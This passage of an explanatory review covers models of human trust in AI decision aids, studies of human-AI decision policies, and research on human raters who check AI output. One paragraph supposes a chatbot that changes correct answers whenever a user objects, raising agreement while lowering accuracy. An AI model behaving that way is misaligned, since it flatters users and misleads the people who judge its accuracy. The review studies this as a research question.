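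They also describe the types with low penalties as more trusting, because these types accept advice more often when C is below 50%, but these types also accept it less often when C is above 50%. When C is 40%, the rarer income type accepts advice 36% of the time and the more common type 15%. When C is 60%, the figures are 64% and 85%. The rarer type is less consistent, which is different from being more trusting. The model doesn't represent trust as a weight on the aid's evidence, since everyone in it gives the aid and themselves equal weight.

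It is also unclear whether the types describe people. The method predicts a new decision by finding earlier decisions with similar case details and advice, and using their mixture of types. Two people who see the same loan application and advice therefore get the same prediction. The model may be capturing differences between cases at least as much as differences between people.

The model had the lowest log loss in all three tasks, including 0.491 for loans against 0.515 for the best rival, and 0.656 for income against 0.704. However, giving every choice a 50% chance would score 0.693, so by this measure the model was only slightly better than that baseline on income, and its rivals were worse. Its accuracy was 63.2% for loans and 80.5% for income, slightly below the best rival's in both tasks.

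Lu and colleagues also report F1 scores, which measure how well a model finds cases of one of the two answers. For loans, an accuracy of 63.2% and an F1 of 0.774 are possible together only if the model got almost no cases of the other answer right, so always predicting the same answer would have been about as accurate. For income, the highest possible F1 with an accuracy of 80.5% is about 0.89, but the paper gives 0.913. Either the accuracy or the F1 must be wrong, unless the researchers calculated F1 in an unusual way.

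*Mix and Match* did better at inferring what people would have decided alone. Lu and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a model trained on real unaided decisions. The two were about equally accurate, but *Mix and Match* was more accurate when there were few unaided decisions to train on.

### Settings from one task may not suit another

Suppose the shop fits a model to its review moderators and wants to use it for the staff who check refunds. If the settings carry over, the shop needs no new experiment. The table above suggests they may not, because the loan task has three types of decision-maker instead of two and most of its penalties are much lower than those in the other tasks. However, the three datasets came from separate studies, so the people may have differed as well as the tasks.

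Part of this apparent failure may come from the identification problem, though. The product in the last column is the only combination of the two numbers that affects choices. Averaged over the types, it was almost the same in every task, at 8.1 for loans and 7.8 for both diabetes and income. This could be a coincidence or a result of using the same fitting method each time, but a modeller who compared only the penalties would have missed it.

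A model can also fail when applied to a new group of people. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, describe Clare's model of people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. In the model, operators with less trust intervene more, which improves performance unless they become overloaded. The model therefore predicted that lowering people's initial trust would help. When Clare tested this, average performance was the same whether initial trust had been raised, lowered or left alone, and people with lowered trust made more errors. The prediction held only for frequent players of video games, who could probably handle the extra work.

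Clare's model also predicted that higher expectations would improve performance. To raise their expectations, participants in the experiment were shown a graph comparing their progress with that of high performers. The graph probably frustrated them and lowered their expectations instead. The prediction might have been correct, but no one could use the model to work out how to change an expectation.

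Hussein and colleagues note that a model with every known influence on trust would need extensive experiments to set its parameters. Modellers can reduce this experimental work by keeping a model's structure and re-estimating only a few numbers for each person or task. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li and colleagues first modelled how people in general judge diabetes cases, then estimated only the effect of the aid for each new person. With less data per person, their predictions became only slightly worse, while those of a standard method trained from scratch for each person became much worse. This shows that data from some people can help predict the judgements of others doing the same task, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether it also helps with a different task.

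### A formula that gives worse aids more trust

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues have proposed a unified framework for these problems. It adds up a medium-term part of trust, a short-term part and an effect of the environment:

trust = medium-term trust + short-term trust + environment

They give an example for an operator who can turn automation on and off. In it,

medium-term trust = average relative risk × reliance × share of losses

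Relative risk is the failure rate with the automation on divided by the failure rate under manual control. Reliance is the fraction of time the automation has been on. The share of losses is the fraction of all lost points that the operator lost while using the automation, so a larger share means worse performance. Short-term trust is the recent relative risk multiplied by a measure of recent use, which is 1 while the automation is on and shrinks after the operator turns it off.

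The framework's main attraction is that all these quantities can be measured during a task. But the medium-term formula works backwards. Suppose an operator uses the automation half the time, does the same number of tasks with and without it, loses one point per failure, and fails on 20% of tasks when working manually.

| Automation's failure rate | Relative risk | Reliance | Share of losses | Medium-term trust |
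| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

Under Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues' formula, the automation that fails four times as often gets eight times as much trust, and one that never failed would get none. They write that trust is large when relative risk is high and "the automation's performance is bad", but they don't explain why it should be, and they don't test the formula against people's ratings.

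The formula gives a trust of zero when someone constantly uses a perfect machine, which makes it hard to defend even as a way to infer trust from behaviour. On that reading, leaving a failing machine running would show a lot of trust, but constant use of a perfect machine should leave the person's trust unknown. Replacing relative risk with its inverse, and the share of losses with the share lost under manual control, would swap the two results in the table. But reliance would still be part of how the formula defines trust, so trust defined this way couldn't explain reliance.

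The example also omits the long timescale and leaves the environment term undefined, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. It has no term for self-confidence or for belief in a particular answer. Its timescales can help researchers decide what to measure and when, but the formula doesn't combine the factors in a way that can predict trust.

### Advice as a change in how people weigh information

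*Decoding AI's Nudge* is narrower and unifies different forms of help with the same decision. Li and colleagues assume that people give each detail of a case a weight and add up the results to get the log-odds of an answer. An aid "nudges" people by changing these weights.

Suppose a moderator scores each review from 0 to 1 for exaggerated praise and for length, and gives praise a weight of 1 and length a weight of −2. A review with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 has log-odds of 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, or a 45% chance of being fake. The classifier then marks it "fake, 90%". The model multiplies the moderator's personal nudge, say 0.5 for each detail, by 0.9 and adds the result to both weights. The weights become 1.45 and −1.55, which raises the log-odds to 0.385 and the chance of a fake to 60%. A verdict of "genuine" would lower the weights. Someone who distrusts the aid has a negative nudge and moves away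 from its advice.

If people answer before seeing the advice, the model uses their first answer to correct its estimate of their weights, then applies one nudge if the aid agreed and a different one if it disagreed. If the aid highlights important details instead of giving an answer, the nudge is the share of attention that moves to those details.

Changing the weights has the same effect as adding evidence to the log-odds, so the model resembles the rational benchmark more than it first appears to. But the amount added grows with the case's scores, so no advice would move the moderator on a review that scored zero on everything. The amount is also proportional to the aid's confidence, so advice given at 50% has more than half the effect of advice given at 90%, whereas in the benchmark advice at 50% has no effect.

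Li and colleagues tested the model on 149 people who judged 30 diabetes cases each with one of the three kinds of help. They used half of each person's decisions to fit the model and the rest to test it.

| Kind of help | Log loss, nudge model | Log loss, best rival | Accuracy, nudge model | Accuracy, best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice with the case | 0.435 | 0.522 | 80.0% | 76.8% |
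| Advice after a first answer | 0.413 | 0.446 | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Highlighted details only | 0.563 | 0.549 | 71.5% | 72.8% |

For highlighted details, ordinary logistic regression had a lower log loss and slightly higher accuracy than the nudge model, so the paper's claim that its model "consistently outperforms" its rivals doesn't hold there. The nudge model also had an advantage because it had data on how the 53 unaided people had judged such cases, while the standard methods had only 15 decisions from each person. Some of its lead may come from this extra information rather than from the idea of a nudge.

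Li and colleagues also gave participants a three-question test of whether they tend to think things through or go with their first intuition. Advice shown with the case had a larger estimated effect on the most reflective people. The researchers suggest that these people noticed how accurate the aid was (87%), but participants didn't learn during the task whether its answers were correct.

The result may come from the identification problem instead. When people saw the advice together with the case, the model used an average person's unaided opinion for everyone. If reflective people were better at the task, they would have agreed with an accurate aid more often even without seeing its advice, and the model would have counted that agreement as influence. The group that answered before seeing the advice provides a partial check. In that group, reflective people again showed a larger effect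 when the aid agreed with their first answer. When it disagreed, which is the clearest test of influence, the difference was not statistically significant.

The model represents beliefs about each case, and the direction and size of the nudge represent something like trust. It doesn't describe how beliefs or trust change over time, because Li and colleagues deliberately left out learning.

### Would fewer parameters be better?

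Some researchers think modellers should stop adding terms to their models. They borrow from dynamical systems analysis, the mathematical study of how systems change over time, and treat the decision to use automation as a phase transition. An operator may grow uneasy gradually but turn the automation off all at once, much as cooling water freezes at a particular temperature. A model would then need to track only the few conditions that cause the sudden change, and it would be simple enough to run while the operator works.

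The models covered so far give this argument some support. The threshold in Gao and Lee's model mattered far more to its fit than the delay that separates trust from belief. Williams and colleagues needed 152 numbers to describe players of a simple game, and some of the resulting trust states made little psychological sense. *Mix and Match* uses two parameters where one would be enough.

A simple model is less useful for changing what people do. A single number for how much a moderator leans towards the classifier might predict every switch, but it wouldn't show whether a moderator who ignores good advice underrates the classifier or overrates themselves. Extra terms are worth adding when researchers can measure them separately and when they would lead to different remedies. Belief about the aid and self-confidence meet these conditions more easily than trust does, because both can be compared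 with actual records.

### When the aid responds to the person

John Lee, who helped build many of these models, and Erin Chiou proposed in 2021 that researchers should study trust as a relationship. Most models treat it as one person's response to information about an aid. In Chiou and Lee's account, the person and the aid influence each other, and trust is tied to cooperation. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, including Chiou, say that the theory is still conceptual, that applying it means specifying the goals in each situation, and that few researchers have tried to build models on it.

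Their own review keeps to the one-way view, but that view is harder to defend for chatbots, which can change their answers when a user objects. Suppose the moderator's classifier were a chatbot that changed its answer after half of all objections, whether or not it had been right. If the moderator never objected, it would be right on 80 reviews in 100. If the moderator objected to all 38 disagreements, it would abandon 12 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so it would be right on only 75 reviews but agree with the moderator on 81 instead of 62. A moderator who judged the chatbot by how often it agreed with them would trust it more as its answers got worse, and a model that treated its accuracy as fixed would leave out the cause.

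## Can human-AI decisions be designed without a full model of the person?

A shop that wants more accurate decisions may not need to know why its moderators follow the classifier or ignore it. It could simply record how often they are right when the classifier shows a given number. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show that under certain conditions this record is enough to decide which cases to automate and how much of the classifier's information people should see. Economists call such a record a sufficient statistic, because it contains everything one needs for a particular decision. (The figures below come from the paper's August 2026 version.)

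The record is a function, V(x). For each case, the aid gives a calibrated probability x that one of two possible answers, such as "fake", is right. V(x) is the share of cases that people get right when they see x. If moderators decide correctly on 72 of every 100 reviews marked "60% fake", V(0.6) is 0.72. Their trust, self-confidence and effort affect that figure, but the shop doesn't have to measure any of them.

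### What to automate and what to show

On its own, the aid would choose the more probable answer and be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The shop should therefore automate the cases where V(x), the moderators' accuracy with the aid, is lower than the aid's own accuracy. If moderators get only 82% right on reviews marked "90% fake", involving them adds eight errors per 100 reviews. People who used Bayes' rule would never do worse than the aid, because they could always copy its answer.

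The shop can also hide detail by showing "probably fake" for every review above 70%, or by showing nothing at all. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people's accuracy after such a message depends only on the average probability of the cases it covers. If the reviews marked "probably fake" are fake 85% of the time on average, moderators should do as well with those words as with "85%". The shop can then predict the accuracy of any policy without trying it. It finds V at the average probability for each message, then averages these values, weighted by how many cases get each message.

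Suppose the classifier's confidence is 60% for half of the reviews and 90% for the other half, and a moderator who is right 70% of the time alone uses Bayes' rule. At 60%, the moderator's own evidence is stronger, so they follow it and are right 70% of the time. At 90%, they follow the classifier and are right 90% of the time, so the average is 80%. If the shop instead shows 75% for every review, the moderator always follows the classifier and is right 75% of the time, five percentage points less than with the exact numbers.

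In this example V is convex, which means a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Halfway between 60% and 90%, the line is at 80% and V is at 75%. When V is convex everywhere, hiding detail never helps, so the shop should show the exact number for every case it leaves to people.

Suppose the moderator counts their own evidence twice, and the classifier's numbers are 80% and 90%. At 80%, the moderator still follows their own opinion and is right 70% of the time. At 90%, they follow the classifier, so their average accuracy is again 80%. But if the shop shows 85% for every review, that is just enough to outweigh the doubled evidence, so the moderator always follows the classifier and is right 85% of the time. V is not convex in this case, and hiding detail raises accuracy by five percentage points. Automating all of these reviews would also give 85%,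 so the shop would need to hide detail only if a person had to make the final decision.

### Testing the predictions

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. For each one, participants saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The researchers had recalibrated these probabilities using the correct answers. Participants could look things up, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and saw the right answer after each statement.

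People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI showed 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it showed less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. V appeared to be convex, and a statistical test gave no evidence against this.

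*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) used V to design policies for a second stage and registered them in advance. In September 2024, each of 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Policy | The AI decides alone when it shows | What people see on the rest | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
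| Automation, exact number | Below 33% or above 69% | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, no number | Up to 39%, or 68% and above | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| No automation, exact number | Never | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No automation, three signals | Never | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No automation, no number | Never | Only that 65% of statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

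Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. But the two policies with automation were easier to predict, because the AI decided more than half of the statements and the researchers used the same calculated accuracy for those statements in both the prediction and the result.

The largest error was in the predicted value of showing people the AI's number when they make every decision. V predicted a gain of 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. Part of the gap arose because the second group did slightly worse than the first under the same policy. When estimated from the second group, V still predicted a gain of 5.5 points.

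The policy with three signals is a more convincing test. Participants who saw 24% were judging statements that the AI had put at anywhere from 0% to 40%. V predicted that participants would be right 73% of the time when they saw 24% and 79% when they saw 81%, and they were right 73% and 78% of the time. A designer who assumed that people would do as well on these statements as they did without the AI's number would have predicted 61% and 74%.

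### Why did assistance add so little?

With the AI deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its number on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. V was nearly flat over the range left to people, because the AI's number carries little information when the AI is uncertain. The number was informative when the AI was confident, but the AI did better on those cases without people.

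The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, because people did better than the AI on the statements it was unsure about. They didn't need to see the AI's number to do so. People spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement under the policy that showed the number and 16 seconds under the policy that hid it, counting automated statements as zero. This was partly because the policy that hid the number automated more statements.

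Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a computer combining people's reported probabilities with the AI's would have been right 75.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the best policy in the experiment. The people who gave those reports judged about 73.3% of the same statements correctly, so at least 7.7% of their errors came from combining the evidence badly.

### Confident advice and effort

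People also worked less when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI showed 100% than when it showed 50%. The statements rated 100% may have been easier, so a better test compares people who saw the number with people who didn't. On statements that the AI put above 75%, seeing the number reduced the time people spent by 7 seconds and the share of statements on which they used outside sources by 11 percentage points. On statements between 25% and 75%, the reductions were 1 second and 3 percentage points.

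This loss of effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only their own evidence. Seeing the AI's number lowered that rate by 0.1 percentage points overall and by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated below 25%.

The effect can be larger in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters with a more precise AI reduced their effort by nearly 40% and were less accurate than those with a less precise one. In such a case, V would not be convex, and a designer who couldn't automate would do better to show people less information.

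### Overconfidence or distrust of the AI?

V shows that people use confident advice too little, but not whether they overrate their own evidence or underrate the AI's. A company can decide what to automate without knowing the reason, but it needs to know if it wants to train its moderators. Training would also change V, and we can't predict the change from the old V.

To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues had to work out how strong each person's own evidence was. They started with the people who did not see the AI's number, whose reports could reflect only their own evidence and the share of true statements. They recalibrated these reports so that, for example, if 80% of the statements rated at 95% were true, they treated a report of 95% as 80%. They could then see how the strength of people's own evidence varied with the kind of statement and the level of effort.

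The researchers then looked at people who did see the AI's number. They assumed that people with stronger evidence of their own always report a higher number. Suppose that, when the AI shows 80%, a tenth of people have evidence of their own worth more than 90%, and a tenth of the reports are above 97%. Under that assumption, someone whose own evidence is worth 90% must report 97%. Because 65% of the statements are true, the correct combination in log-odds is 2.20 + 1.39 − 0.64 = 2.95, or 95%, so this person's report is too high.

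Repeating this for many values shows which source people misjudge. If their reports change too much with their own evidence while the AI's number stays the same, they are overconfident in themselves. If their reports change too little with the AI's number while their own evidence stays the same, they are underconfident in the AI.

The fact-checkers were mainly overconfident in themselves. When the researchers summarised the rule with one weight for each source, people gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Both weights should be 1 if the evidence is independent. Correcting how people responded to their own evidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 2.2, compared with only 0.1 for correcting how they responded to the AI. The reports from the first stage also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were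 true.

This analysis was not in the researchers' registered plan. Unlike V, it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule, and that the AI's number affects a person's own evidence only through the effort that the researchers measured. The second assumption would fail if someone searched for just as long but looked only for support for the AI's answer.

### Why did radiologists seem different?

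An earlier study by an overlapping team reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. In the paper's August 2026 revision, the radiologists' own evidence has a weight of 0.88 and the AI's has a weight of 0.26. The team concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and ignored its overlap with their own.

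Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

The two studies also measured people's own evidence differently. The radiology study took the reports that radiologists gave without the AI at face value, which can hide overconfidence. A radiologist who reports 95% when only 80% is justified, both with and without the AI, will seem to give their own evidence the right weight. When the radiology team recalibrated the reports, the weights became 0.64 for the radiologists' own evidence and 0.60 for the AI's. The radiologists then no longer underweighted the AI much relative to themselves, although the model fitted the data much less well. The weight on their own evidence was still below 1, so there was still no sign of overconfidence. The difference in method may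 explain why the radiologists seemed to distrust the AI more than themselves, but not why only the fact-checkers seemed overconfident.

The overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's may also matter. The radiologists and their AI looked at the same X-ray, whereas the fact-checkers could search the internet and GPT-4o could not. Overlapping evidence deserves less weight, so some of the radiologists' discounting may have been sensible. The team's tests favoured a model in which radiologists discount the AI by the same proportion every time, regardless of what they saw in each X-ray. That constant discount could come from distrust or from a rough allowance for overlap.

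The fact-checkers also saw the right answer beside the AI's number after every statement, which may have taught them to believe the number. The radiologists apparently had no such feedback. Because the studies differed in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. A useful next step would be to give professional fact-checkers the same statements as the amateurs.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

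V describes people, so in principle a designer can keep using it when the aid improves, and needs to know only how often the new aid shows each probability. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was among the strongest in mid-2026. They gave it 5,000 of the statements and let it search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
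| People decide everything, seeing the AI's number | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who saw GPT-4o's number would be slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone, but people who saw Sol's number would be 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone. The best policy would still leave about one statement in seven to people, but it would be less than half a point more accurate than Sol alone. Most of the statements left to people fall near the edge of the range where people do better than the AI, so people add little accuracy on each one.

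Even that small gain may be an overestimate. GPT-4o couldn't search the web, so people could often look up information it lacked. This probably helps explain why they were right 62% of the time when it showed 50%. Sol has already searched, so if it still shows 50%, the answer is probably hard to find, and people are unlikely to do as well as V predicts. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes V stays the same when the AI changes, but did not test this by having people work with Sol.

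Some of Sol's apparent errors came from mistakes in the database. The researchers checked 20 of its answers that disagreed with the official labels and found that 12 of those labels were wrong or ambiguous. If the same proportion held for all such disagreements, Sol's true error rate would be about 5% instead of 14%.

### Does V stay the same when the policy changes?

People who did not see the AI's number did better than V predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also fairly easy for people. The prediction came from statements that the AI put at about 65%, which tend to be hard. When people know only that 65% of all statements are true, the statements they judge include many easy ones.

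In an extreme case, this could make V useless. Suppose a moderator knows everything the classifier knows, and both are certain about every review. If half of the reviews are fake and the shop hides the classifier's numbers, the moderator learns from the classifier only that the chance of a fake is 50%, but still gets every review right. V(0.5), measured on reviews that neither of them can judge, would predict that the moderator gets half of them right. The overlap between what the person and the AI know is the central quantity in the model by Amin and colleagues, and V is least reliable where this overlap is large. In the fact-checking experiment, the correlation between people's own assessments and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The resulting error was too small to change which policy was best.

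The method also assumes that wording doesn't matter. The fact-checking experiment didn't test this, because every policy used numbers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) used words instead. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is how the AI arrives at its recommendations.) The 377 participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw the AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. They revised it most when the recommendation contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The pattern was the same whether or not they had information about the AI's accuracy.

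Adding weighted log-odds predicts something different. Under that rule, advice with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves a belief from 50% to 80%, but from 5% only to 17%. Two other rules fitted people's average answers better. In one, people move a fixed fraction of the way towards a typical belief for that recommendation. If the typical belief is 75% and the fraction is 30%, someone at 50% moves to 57.5% and someone at 5% to 26%. A V measured with percentages may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do with verbal advice.

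People may also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether the radiologists became more accurate. But a hospital that had estimated V in the first few months would probably have needed to estimate it again.

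Automation makes this harder, because once the AI alone decides the cases it is confident about, the hospital can no longer measure how well people do on them. The hospital could solve this by still sending a random sample of those cases to people.

The radiologists also differed widely. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. A single V averages over such differences. That averaging mattered little in fact-checking, where separate policies for groups such as high- and low-effort participants would have raised predicted accuracy by at most half a point.

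### Calibration, two answers and the truth

Calibration is the easiest condition to meet, because a designer with enough past cases can recalibrate the aid's numbers. The designer could instead exaggerate the numbers to offset people's underuse of confident advice, but Agarwal and colleagues predict that the gain would disappear once people learned what the numbers meant. They considered an AI that shows 100% whenever the true probability is at least 75%, and 0% whenever it is 32% or less. Without any automation, predicted accuracy is 73.5% with honest numbers and 74.7% with exaggerated numbers that people take at face value. It falls to 73.3% once people learn what the exaggerated numbers mean.

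The restriction to two answers is more serious. V depends on two probabilities instead of one when there are three possible answers, and on 15 when there are 16, as in Tejeda and colleagues' image task. The theory still works, but the designer needs far more data to estimate V. A chatbot's advice on planning a camping trip has no fixed list of answers.

Finally, calculating V requires knowing which answers were right. Most of the conditions in the chest X-ray study have no definitive test, so the team measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced radiologists. If an aid spots something that those five miss, its answer counts as an error and a radiologist who overrules it counts as correct. This could happen more often as the aid improves, and the designer would then leave people some cases that the aid should decide.

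## What do these models offer people who check the work of AI systems?

Developers usually need people's judgements to find out how often an aid is right, and AI companies collect these on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) notes that developers also use human judgements to build safety filters and benchmarks, yet most major papers on this training method don't report how much the raters agreed. Some developers replace human raters with cheaper AI ones, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many still use some human ratings to maintain quality.

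When raters use an AI aid, misplaced trust can distort their ratings. Suppose the shop measures its classifier against the moderator's final decisions. The two initially agree on 62 reviews in 100. If the moderator switches to the classifier's answer on 60% of the other 38, agreement rises to about 85. The classifier then appears to be right 85% of the time instead of the true 80%, and more trust would raise that figure further. A new classifier trained on these decisions would learn some of the old one's mistakes.

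Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found this kind of inflation in an experiment with 410 people who labelled texts. Suggestions from a language model did not make the participants faster, but the participants felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions. Language models scored significantly better when the researchers graded them against those labels. The experiment shows that the labels moved towards the model's, but not whether they became worse, because the texts had several defensible labels.

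### Combining ratings by confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways Google DeepMind could use AI to check the facts in its chatbot's answers. One collects human and AI ratings separately and chooses between them according to the AI's confidence. The other gives human raters an AI assistant.

The researchers used 1,918 sentences from the chatbot's answers to real users, which specially trained raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. They ran the AI rater 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its stated confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

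The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the majority vote was more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, which is 1.6 points higher than the AI alone, or about 30 more correct sentences. This gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

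This method doesn't need a model of trust, because the raters never see the AI's verdict. A company needs to know only how accurate people and the AI are at each level of the AI's confidence, which is much like the record V. The method also requires the AI to be less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions about subjects including general knowledge, long texts and deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the combination 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect choice between the two would have scored about 78%. But the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence couldn't be used to identify those questions.

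### Which kinds of help led to over-reliance?

Jain and colleagues also tested whether an assistant could improve people's ratings of the 280 difficult sentences. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. (The 45% is calculated from the other figures.)

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
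| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's stated confidence didn't prevent this, although that confidence was fairly well calibrated and never above 62% on these sentences. Raters also over-relied significantly on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without any reasoning. When the AI was wrong, seeing only the verdict or only the quotations and reasoning also lowered accuracy, but these effects were not statistically significant.

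Showing only search results made no difference. A "debate" format, in which raters saw one output with arguments that the sentence was accurate and another with arguments that it was not, also made no difference, perhaps because they had so much to read.

The verdict should have had little influence by the rational benchmark. A verdict that is right 60.5% of the time has log-odds of 0.43, while the average rater's own answer, right 67.3% of the time, has log-odds of 0.72, so raters should have switched answers only when they were less sure than usual. One possible explanation for the verdict's larger influence is that raters counted the same evidence twice, once when they read the quotations and again when they read a verdict based on them. The experiment didn't test this.

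The search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The evidence for this is modest (p = 0.023), because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none had any effect, nine independent comparisons would have about a one in five chance of producing at least one result this strong.

The researchers then showed the quotations to another group of raters, whose majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining this vote with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, two points more than with unassisted raters. But practice may explain more of this gain than the quotations do. The group was open to people who had taken part before, and its members were individually right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, practised raters were right 74.1% of the time without help.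 The combined accuracy in that round was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, less often than those without help.

A bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance either. Raters could earn an extra hour's pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

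Xu and colleagues found a similar result with a different form of help. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the 122 questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. Accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong, so most of the gain came from adopting the AI's correct answers.

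A model that describes trust in an assistant with a single number would miss much of this, because raters relied on the same assistant to very different degrees depending on what they saw. To choose a display, a company needs to know how accurate its raters are with each one, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. As with V, it must measure this again as the raters gain experience. A trust model would save work if it could predict how raters would respond to a new display, but none of the models described earlier has been shown to do this.

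### Checking an AI that is usually right

People who check a capable AI system's work often start out expecting it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The study is part of research on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge.

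In their first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation, and the model alone was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants. This difference was not statistically significant, but the group that read both arguments did better on questions the model got wrong.

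People in the second experiment had more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions. For each question, they gave a probability for each possible answer, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and revised their probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave final probabilities. Half of them also saw six questions GPT-4 suggested they look into.

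The suggested questions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Copying GPT-4 would therefore have worked as well as 20 minutes of research. Legal, medical and Lojban experts examined the suggestions for the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

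On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer during their research, even when it was wrong. One participant who found no evidence against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

That reasoning can be sound in a single case. Suppose research reveals a contradiction for 40% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Finding no contradiction then multiplies the odds that the AI is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which adds 0.41 to the log-odds. Finding one divides the odds by 4, which subtracts 1.39. Over all the wrong answers, the average change is

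0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39 = −0.31

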